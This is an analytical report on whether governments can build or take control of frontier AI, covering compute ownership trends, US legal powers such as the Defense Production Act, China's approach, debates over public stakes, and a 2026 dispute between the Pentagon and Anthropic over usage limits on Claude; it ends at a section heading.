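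In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge in Tennessee with about 28,000 AI chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips. Its hardware cost about $7 billion. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, and El Capitan had 22 per cent of Colossus's performance. The performance of the best company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and that of the best public machines by 1.9, so the public machines' performance relative to the company machines fell by about 30 per cent a year.

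The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues think the missing data make the shift towards company ownership look smaller than it was, because governments usually publish details of their computers and companies often don't. Governments can also use computers they don't own by renting them from companies through the cloud.

Most other states are in a much worse position. Researchers use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing power. In March 2025 the machines in the data had the performance of 850,000 H100s in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. The EU total, public and private, was a quarter of Colossus's. The United States also controls exports of the best chips, so an allied government would need American permission to catch up. China's government has other ways of directing its companies, but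 it too has fewer and mostly worse chips. The rest of this section is therefore mainly about the United States.

### People

In the early 1940s most nuclear physicists worked at universities, and the Army could easily match a professor's salary. AI researchers used to work at universities too. Pilz and colleagues cite a study finding that academic institutions built about 65 per cent of large machine learning models in 2012 and 10 per cent in 2023.

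The government can't match what these researchers earn. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, enough to pay more than 300 civil servants at the federal pay limit over the same period. That was an extreme case during intense competition for researchers, but ordinary offers from AI companies also include shares that may become very valuable, which a government can't offer. In December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The plan might attract some capable young engineers, but it is unlikely to attract the people who lead training runs.

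The Energy Department can partly avoid the pay limit on civil servants. Universities and companies run most of its national laboratories under contract, so the limit doesn't apply directly to the staff. But researchers also want to work with the best models and the most chips, and for now companies have both. Many of the leading researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who generally can't get a security clearance.

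### Orders instead of purchases

Companies can't always buy as much computing capacity as they want. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late with capacity it had ordered. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). When buyers are all waiting for the same chips and power connections, priority access can help more than a larger budget.

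The US government may have that right under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* explains that the president can use it to make companies accept contracts and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Read literally, the Act would let a government project take so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model. It is disputed whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

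Berg and Ho suggest that a project could secure electricity in a similar way, by having its power equipment delivered first and requisitioning the output of nearby power stations.

The president could order a company to hand over computing time but couldn't use the Act's priority rules to make its researchers work for the state, because those rules exclude employment contracts. An order also can't create chips, so every chip that a state project took in its first year would come from a company's research or from its paying customers. Most of the world's best chips are made in Taiwan, where American orders have no force.

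### How large could a national project be?

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a US national project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations, are the usual measure of the computing used to train a model. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the national project's model would take about 10,000 times as much. Berg and Ho assumed that the project would have all the money and political support it needed and would combine most of the private sector's computing power, but they did not predict that it would happen.

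The estimate starts from three years of spending at Apollo's peak level, $244 billion a year, less a fifth for costs other than hardware. It assumes that a dollar would buy 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in the first year and 30 per cent more each year after that. The machine would then run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed. Using a less precise number format would double that speed.

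244 × 10⁹ × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

A projection of Nvidia's sales to American buyers, made as a check, gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The headline figure lies between the two results.

Berg and Ho's electricity estimate looks too low. They put the need at 7.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than New York City uses on average, and thought the 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity newly planned for 2027 could cover it. But Colossus needed about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Even if efficiency improved by 34 per cent a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found, a machine of 27 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 would need about 18 GW. Nearly all of the difference seems to come from the 40 per cent utilisation. Berg and Ho appear to have cut the power to 40 per cent as well, but chips that do 40 per cent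 of their theoretical work usually draw much more than 40 per cent of their maximum power. The project could still spread the work over several sites, as some companies reportedly have.

They acknowledged other problems. A war over Taiwan might lead Washington to start a project, but it would also cut off many of the chips. Engineers need to run a series of smaller experiments before a very large run, and more money doesn't shorten these much. The estimate also doesn't account for how much such a huge order would raise prices.

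The end of 2027 is no longer realistic, because the estimate assumed heavy spending from 2025 and no such project is publicly known. Private spending has also outgrown the estimate's budget, which was $244 billion a year for three years, or $732 billion in total. The four companies plan to spend about that much in 2026 alone.

A state that absorbed the AI companies would take the lead at once, provided that their staff kept working, whereas a state laboratory that competed with them would start far behind. Even with no extra money or electricity, putting the existing computers under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, which Berg and Ho consider worth about a year of progress.

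### What the US government is building

The largest federal AI programme is the Genesis Mission. President Donald Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one system, which it would use to train scientific models and build AI agents that can help run experiments. The department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

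Several new computers will support this work. In October 2025 the department announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. Solstice will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Equinox will have 10,000. Oak Ridge is to get two machines, Lux and Discovery, through a partnership with the chip-maker AMD worth about $1 billion. Companies supply machines and capital under the Oak Ridge deal and share the computing power with the government, so the state doesn't fully control those computers.

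A Blackwell chip has a little over twice the performance of an H100, so the full Solstice machine would be somewhat more powerful than Colossus was in March 2025. But it would have about half the performance that Pilz and colleagues' trend gives for the world's leading machine in June 2026.

The plans announced in 2025 described models for particular sciences and did not include a general model to rival the companies' models. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which suggests that it meant to get its general models from them. The Genesis Mission shares the Manhattan Project's rhetoric and some of its laboratories, but it is a programme for using AI in science and doesn't resemble the AGI project that Aschenbrenner forecast in *Situational Awareness*.

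A lack of hardware only partly explains why the US government trails companies in AI. On paper, its El Capitan supercomputer could train a model the size of GPT-4 in about two weeks. Grok 3, one of the largest models of early 2025, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take El Capitan about nine months. (Both times assume that El Capitan runs at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, and it could be a good deal slower.) But the government built El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone there has trained a frontier model. The government could have bought larger computers sooner if it had wanted to compete, but so far it has mostly chosen to buy AI from companies.

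### Could a government be secretly ahead?

Tomasik thought the military might already have a secret lead in AI, and public statistics can't rule that out. Governments have kept major projects secret before. The US Air Force first flew the F-117 stealth fighter in 1981 and did not acknowledge it until 1988. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and few of them knew what they were making.

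Secrecy worked less well against people who knew what to look for. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project sent details of the bomb to Moscow. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that a bomb project must be under way. If a few dozen well-known AI researchers left their companies and stopped publishing, their former colleagues would notice much sooner than Flyorov did.

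Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips, and public estimates suggest that it shipped about 2 million H100s in 2024. A secret copy of Colossus would have needed about a tenth of those, when every large buyer was complaining about shortages. It would also have drawn 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, and given off nearly all of it as heat that satellites can detect. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that countries can probably see one another's AI projects fairly well as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

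A cluster a quarter the size of Colossus would have cost less than $2 billion and used about 75 megawatts, which a large military base could plausibly supply. The US intelligence agencies could have paid for one, since they have a combined budget of about $100 billion, much of it secret. In theory, the cluster could have trained a model the size of Grok 3 in about eight months. With the right staff, a secret laboratory could probably have come close to the best public models of early 2025. Staying ahead is much harder, because the companies' largest machines have kept growing. On the trend Pilz and colleagues found, the hardware for the leading computer would cost about $14 billion by mid-2026 and $25 billion a year later.

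The best argument for a secret lead is that a government team might have found a much more efficient way to train models, since an idea is far easier to hide than a data centre. GCHQ needed only a few mathematicians to discover public-key cryptography. But new training methods often work on small models and fail on large ones, so the team would still need to test its idea at scale. Thousands of researchers outside government are also looking for the same improvements.

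An agency could also get ahead in one field, such as breaking into computer networks, by training a commercial model further on its own secret data. If it did this inside a company's data centre, the company would know that the agency was a customer, but the chips and electricity would look like ordinary business to everyone else. A lead of this kind seems considerably more likely than a hidden general model better than any company's. The state would still depend on the company for the underlying model.

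The government's public behaviour is weak evidence against a large secret lead in AI. The Pentagon buys commercial chatbots, and the Energy Department has gone to some of the same companies for help. A government with a much better general model would have less reason to do either, although it might still buy commercial products for ordinary work to keep its own model secret.

The data can't settle the matter, because Pilz and colleagues could account for only a small part of the world's AI chips, and nobody has published how many the intelligence agencies own or rent. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report how much computing infrastructure they have. That would help officials see what the companies have, but the public wouldn't necessarily learn anything about classified machines.

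There is even less evidence about whether researchers would cooperate. Berg and Ho's pooled project needs researchers from rival companies to work together under government control, perhaps for less money and with much less freedom to publish. Some would consider it a duty in a national emergency and others would resign, but no survey or past case gives a good idea of how many would do each.

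## How can a state take control of AI that companies have built?

A government that starts behind the AI companies can try to take control of them instead of competing with them. It could take over most of a company's important decisions through permits, contracts and orders while the shareholders kept all their shares. Owning shares also doesn't guarantee a state any say in those decisions.

### Seeing, permitting, directing and owning

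State control of AI comes in roughly four stages, similar to those that The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts for the United States. Suppose a company is training a model that will be very good at breaking into computer networks.

Officials first want to see what the company is doing. The company has to report its large training runs, and government staff test the model before release, but the company still makes every decision. The US government already does some of this by agreement, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A June 2026 executive order also set up a voluntary 30-day channel for early access.

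At the second stage, the company needs *permission* for certain decisions. Officials may decide which customers can use the model or forbid the company to publish the weights, but they can't choose what the company works on.

Next, officials *direct* some of the work. The company has to fill government orders first, part of its research becomes classified, and its most capable models move to secure sites. If officials also choose what the company trains next, they probably make at least half of the important decisions, which is this report's threshold for control.

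Finally, the state *owns* the company or part of it, by buying shares or by seizing it.

Two American deals from 2025 show that the stages can come in a different order. The government gained more control from one share in US Steel than from its stake in the chip-maker Intel. It took about 10 per cent of Intel for up to $8.9 billion, but it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Its "golden share" in US Steel lets it veto some corporate decisions. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the administration used that share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

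### Which powers does the US government have?

In *AI Policy Levers* (2021), Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Jade Leung and colleagues ranked eleven tools by how likely the US government was to use them on AI for national security. Research funding came first, export controls third, secrecy orders sixth, the Defense Production Act eighth, and nationalisation last.

Parts of that ranking are out of date. Export controls became central in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The Defense Production Act now ranks higher, because President Joe Biden used it on AI companies in 2023 and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use a much stronger part of it.

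| Power | What it allows | What triggers it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Putting government orders first, making companies accept them, allocating goods and services | The president finds it necessary for national defence | Possibly at products the company doesn't already make |
| Contract terms | Conditions on the models that the government buys | A company wants the contract | The company can refuse the work |
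| Export controls | Requiring a licence to send technology abroad or share it with foreign citizens | The Commerce Department lists the technology | Published material and purely domestic use |
| Secrecy orders | Forbidding an inventor to disclose an invention | A patent application that a defence agency considers dangerous | Inventions that nobody tries to patent |
| Emergency economic powers | Blocking transactions and freezing assets | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Property in which no foreigner has an interest |
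| Taking property | Moving ownership to the state | A law that authorises it, for a public use | The owner must receive fair value |

### The Defense Production Act

The Act's weakest relevant power, in Title VII, lets the government collect information from industry. Biden used it in a 2023 order that required AI companies to report on their training runs and safety tests. The government has since rescinded the order.

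Title I is far stronger. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes two powers in it. The first lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' orders. If an AI company doesn't have enough computing power to serve everyone, it must serve the Pentagon first, but with the same product everyone else gets. The government uses this power routinely. The second lets the government impose contracts and allocate goods and services, on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. A state project could use it to get chips. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War, but has barely used the allocation power since.

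How far the allocation power reaches depends on what officials ask for. Suppose a company's terms forbid customers to use its model in autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demands the model without those terms. The government would say this is the same product, because the weights haven't changed. The company would say the restrictions are part of its service and it sells no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the power arguably favours the government.

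If the Pentagon wanted the company to retrain the model so that it stopped refusing certain requests, that would look much more like ordering a new product. Some agencies believe the Act lets them order things a company doesn't normally make, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge who has studied the Act, points out that it doesn't clearly give them that power. Courts have become suspicious of agencies that claim enormous powers based on vague wording. The company could also argue that choosing how its model responds is a form of speech. In a similar dispute in 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the FBI was relying on a much weaker law than the Act.

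Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. This exception could matter a great deal, because the department answers to the president.

Refusing a valid order is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Or it might give in before any order arrived. Baker observes that the government can sometimes get results through "consultation" just by having a power available.

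Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and lately Congress has done so for short periods. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records a November 2025 extension that ran only to 30 January 2026. The Act was next due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the text of a stopgap budget bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension. President Donald Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that in October the administration used the Act to put $150 million into petrol and diesel production. If the Act can be used this way, it could plausibly cover most of what an AI company does.

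A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would narrow Title I of the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would let a president use Title I only for a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Under current law, the president mainly has to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government can't get enough of it without badly disrupting the civilian market. The new limit might not restrain a determined president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are in force.

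### Contracts, exports, patents and emergencies

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. A contract can change what the military may do with its copy of a model, but it gives officials no say in what the company trains next or sells to others. It also depends on the company wanting the business. (The next section tells what happened when Anthropic refused.)

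Export controls can apply even inside a US laboratory, because the law counts explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export. Many leading AI researchers are foreign citizens, so a control on training methods could determine who is allowed to work on the next model. The Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, so a company could have avoided the control by publishing its weights.

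Secrecy orders, which come from a 1951 law, bar inventors from disclosing what is in their patent applications. Around 6,000 have been in force in recent years. They would be nearly useless against an AI company, because companies protect their weights and training methods by keeping them secret rather than patenting them, and an order can't make anyone hand over a model.

The main emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, would give a president power over an AI company mostly through its foreign investors and customers. A president could freeze a foreign shareholder's stake or stop the company from serving a particular country. In 2024 the Commerce Department used the law to propose requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. The law doesn't let a president confiscate an American company from its American owners. The Supreme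 Court has also shown that it will limit such powers. In early 2026 it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

### The steel mills, 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared the army would run short of ammunition, so on 8 April he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running them, but on the government's behalf.

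The companies sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him the power to take the mills. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies in labour disputes and decided against it. The Defense Production Act allowed some seizures at the time, but Truman's lawyers thought its procedure was too slow for the crisis.

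Later courts have used Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion as the standard test of a president's power. Under it, that power is greatest when Congress has approved what he is doing, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes.

A president couldn't use the Defense Production Act to seize an AI laboratory today. Congress let the act's requisition power lapse on 30 June 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). Other seizure laws survive, including one from 1948 that lets the president take over a plant or mine whose owner refuses certain military orders, but nobody has tested whether that law covers a company whose product is software.

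The ruling limits what a president can do alone, but Congress could authorise a takeover, and it can act quickly in a crisis. In July 2008 it passed a law that let a federal regulator take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that backed much of the US mortgage market. The regulator did so in September and replaced both chief executives. Those companies were close to collapse, so their owners were in no position to resist, whereas a profitable AI company would have much more support in Congress.

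The Constitution would also require the government to pay for what it takes. Google's parent company is worth more than a trillion dollars. A separate laboratory would cost less, and the government might take only its model weights and computers, but the researchers could resign the same day.

Even an illegal seizure might achieve a lot before a court ended it. The government held the steel mills for almost eight weeks and returned them largely unchanged. In that time, officials could copy an AI company's weights and study its training methods. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but it would be hard to check that they had, and they would still remember what they had learned.

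### Is ownership necessary?

The soft-nationalisation thesis, which emerged in 2024 partly as a reply to Aschenbrenner, is that the US government will almost never need to own an AI company. As its security worries grow, the government would use one power after another until it has enough influence. It would take ownership only if every combination of weaker measures failed.

Leading AI laboratories are hard for a state to take over, partly because they are hard to separate from the companies around them. Google's AI researchers, for example, share computers, products and customers with the rest of Google. Taking only the laboratory would wreck the company's plans, and taking the whole company would be extremely expensive. American politicians also tend to think that private competition put the country ahead, and shareholders would fight a takeover in the courts and in Congress.

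The other reason is that weaker measures can be very intrusive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power stations, and the US government could place similar officials inside an AI laboratory. It could demand a seat on the board or the right to approve the chief executive. It could also pressure the cloud company whose computers run the model. The Cairo Review predicts that the result will look like the defence industry, with private owners, secret work, staff with security clearances and priority for the government in a crisis.

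So far this forecast has been more accurate than the forecast of a Manhattan Project. The government has gained new contract terms and early access to models, but it hasn't seized a laboratory. However, the thesis doesn't define how much influence is enough, so nearly any new rule would count as a success for it. A stricter test is who makes the decisions. AI companies still choose what to train and whom to hire, and they usually decide when to release a model, so the US government is well short of control by the threshold used here.

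One of the reasons has also become weaker since 2024, when it was sensible to assume that American politicians disliked state ownership. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its figure from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A Republican administration made most of these deals without asking Congress. Senator Marsha Blackburn, also a Republican, has drafted a bill that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

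Soft control is probably better at stopping things than at getting them done. An official with a veto can hold back a release, but would find it much harder to make a company put its best people on a project those people consider pointless or wrong. No existing power clearly lets a president merge rival laboratories. The Defense Production Act lets the government arrange voluntary agreements between companies, but any company could refuse. If a government decided it needed a single project, as Aschenbrenner expects, it would need willing companies or a new law.

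### When would a state bother?

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe offer a way to judge which technologies deserve attention from the top of a government in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021). They multiply three factors:

strategic value = importance × externality × rivalry

*Importance* is how useful a technology is to the economy or the military. An *externality* is a benefit or harm that falls on people outside the deal, so the companies making the deal have little reason to consider it. *Rivalry* is how much the effects help or hurt one country compared with its competitors. Ding and Dafoe call rivalry "nationalization", but they don't mean state ownership. Because the factors multiply, a technology that scores close to zero on any one of them isn't strategic, even if it scores high on the other two.

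Rivalry can arise in several ways. A country may depend on a rival for something it can't easily replace, as many have for oil. An early lead may be very hard to overcome, as with jet engines. Or a technology may strengthen a whole economy in ways that other countries struggle to copy.

An AI model that finds unknown flaws in software, for example, is important because nearly everything runs on software. The externality is large too. The developer earns money from subscriptions but doesn't pay for the damage if someone steals the model and uses it to shut down a hospital, so it will probably spend too little on guarding the weights. Rivalry is more moderate. An intelligence agency can use the flaws against other countries, but once a software company fixes one, its foreign customers are safer as well. The scores below are illustrative and do not come from Ding and Dafoe.

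| Example | Importance | Externality | Rivalry | Strategic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that finds unknown software flaws | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| The same model after a rival publishes an equally good one | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Customer-service chatbot | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

In the second row, the model is just as dangerous as before, but the state would gain much less by controlling the company that made it. The government would still have good reason to protect its hospitals, but little reason to seize a laboratory whose main product was available to everyone. A state that wants control therefore has to act while the company is well ahead.

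The theory is about what should get a government's attention, and governments often get this wrong. It also doesn't determine which of the four stages to choose, since a high score could justify anything from a reporting rule to a takeover.

The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards stronger measures: a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, the military comes to depend on AI for its operations, China makes a breakthrough, or officials learn about a major training run too late. The first two would raise the score for importance, and the third would raise the score for rivalry. After the fourth, officials couldn't be confident in any of the scores, and they might take control of the company just to find out what it had.

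### China

China could probably nationalise its AI companies overnight, as American writers often assume, but it has less need to. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The US government has no equivalent power to require a licence.

Chinese officials can also influence companies through the Communist Party's channels inside them, data and cybersecurity reviews, and informal instructions that managers have good reason to follow. State bodies buy a lot of AI and decide who gets time on public computing clusters. The agency that supervises China's largest state-owned companies has pushed them to invest more in computing and work with private AI firms. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, adds government purchases of computing services, testing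 of models, and national monitoring of how computing power is used. A company can remain privately owned and still depend on the state for most of its customers and computers.

Where the Chinese state does want ownership, a tiny stake can be enough. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

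This power has a drawback, because the most useful part of an AI laboratory is its staff, who want good chips, contact with researchers abroad and the freedom to try things that may fail. China's policy documents repeatedly discuss pay, job mobility and attracting talent, which the Cairo Review takes as a sign that the Chinese government knows it can't run AI by command. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, one of China's best-known laboratories, to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training repeatedly ran into technical problems, and DeepSeek went back to American chips after a long delay. Officials reasonably wanted China to depend less on foreign suppliers, but the laboratory lost months that it could have spent catching up.

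Travel limits create a similar problem. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. This makes it harder for those employees to leave, but it may also discourage Chinese researchers in California from going home.

The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing would consider formally nationalising an AI company if it became indispensable and resisted guidance, if an AI system caused a major security or political incident, or if war broke out over Taiwan. Even then, Beijing would probably start with tighter licences and more officials inside the company. The review also warns that China may slowly stifle its laboratories, while the United States may leave its own alone until a crisis and then improvise.

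### The argument over ownership in 2026

Trump said on 5 June 2026 that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, wanted the public to own 50 per cent of the large companies. The following month, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) described Sam Altman's proposal that the leading companies each give a 5 per cent stake to American public funds.

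These proposals are mostly about who gets the money. A 5 per cent stake would not bring a government close to first control, and a 50 per cent stake would come close only if the shares carried votes.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes all of them, along with most other forms of state direction. He argues that nobody knows in advance which AI products will work, and that competition between many companies is the best way to find out. He also argues that once officials have favourites, companies will spend their effort on pleasing officials. He cites Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Jimmy Carter put in charge of the board that set airline routes and fares. Kahn found the board so protective of existing airlines that he helped to abolish it. Thierer worries most about speech, because a government with influence over AI companies could influence the answers their models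 give people. This government has shown with the steel plant in Illinois that it uses the influence it has.

Thierer says that if the aim is to share the wealth, the government can do it with ordinary taxes. This is a strong point, because a tax gives officials no vote in company meetings. People who favour government stakes could answer that a company's shares may become enormously valuable years before it pays much tax on its profits.

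They could also answer the argument about speech with one of Thierer's own examples. He describes how the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage. The government owned no shares in those broadcasters. Officials who want to bully an AI company can already use contracts, permits and investigations, so refusing public stakes would leave most of the danger in place. Thierer would probably see this as a reason to take those powers away too.

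Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, tries to design a state stake that avoids the problem. A public fund, separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, would hold a small number of shares with few or no votes. The company would get no protection from competition law, lawsuits or bankruptcy. He thinks companies might welcome this arrangement as political insurance, which worries him because a state that profits from a company may be slower to investigate it.

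That conflict of interest grows with the size of the stake. If a new safety rule would cut the value of a $1 trillion company by a tenth, the federal government would hardly notice the $5 billion loss on a 5 per cent stake. With a 50 per cent stake, it would lose $50 billion, and Treasury officials would object to the rule.

The US government's existing stakes in companies have few of Kalash's safeguards. CBS News contrasts them with the 2008 bank rescues, which Congress approved. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute calls the current portfolio "completely improvised". Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia in late 2026, although he had said in November that he worried about legal problems such as insider trading. He personally holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

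The strongest case for real public ownership is about safety and power. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made it in May 2026, and *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarizes it fairly before disagreeing. Baig and Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which can power or destroy a city and is under state control everywhere. They also fear that a few companies will turn economic power into political power. They think the public has a claim on the profits because it paid for decades of the research and produced much of the data.

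Khanna replies that a state can fence off uranium, while AI is code and knowledge that has already spread to millions of laptops. He also expects state laboratories to be slower and less capable. But he concedes that the nuclear comparison has some force for the few most powerful models. This concession matters more than he suggests, because the models on those laptops are ones that their developers published. A company that keeps its best model private stores it on a limited number of computers, which a state could guard. Baig and Annett's case is therefore strongest for unpublished frontier models, and it would become much weaker if someone published an equally good model.

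## Who decides when a government and an AI company disagree?

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal business. By late November the Pentagon still did not have Claude without the limits, and Anthropic was barred from the Pentagon's supply chain.

The dispute shows how much control a government has over an AI company that it doesn't own. Most companies give way or settle privately, so outsiders seldom learn what would have happened if they had refused. In this case the company refused publicly, and two courts examined the government's response.

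### What the military could already do with Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Much of the detail comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the emails, memos and sworn statements from both sides.

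To prevent misuse of its commercial model, Anthropic trains Claude to behave well, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov had looser versions of these safeguards. Its monitoring software gave each request a risk score but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

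Only the contract enforced these two limits. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic couldn't read the requests, alter the model or switch it off. If officers had broken the terms, the company would probably have learned of it from press reports, if at all.

Before 2026, the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

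### Two limits

In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot website. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two old limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft clauses by email from December until early March.

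Amodei supported the limit on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not reliable enough for them, given what a mistake could do. He supported the limit on mass surveillance mainly because legislators had written the law before AI made new kinds of surveillance possible. For example, if an agency may lawfully buy phone location records and read public posts, a team of analysts could use them to follow a few hundred people, while an AI model might follow everyone in the country. Each step would still be lawful, so a contract that allowed all lawful uses would allow surveillance on that scale.

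The first objection could disappear as models improve. The second would remain until Congress changed the law, and better models would make it stronger.

On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

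Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

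A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such a designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier from certain government work. Hegseth went much further, declaring that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, his declaration would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

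The paperwork followed on the next working day, 2 March, when Michael signed off a four-page memo. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. According to the memo, Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and the risk had grown because the company had been dealing with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

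Other agencies had already acted. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, the personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

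Yet Michael was still negotiating. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The California case

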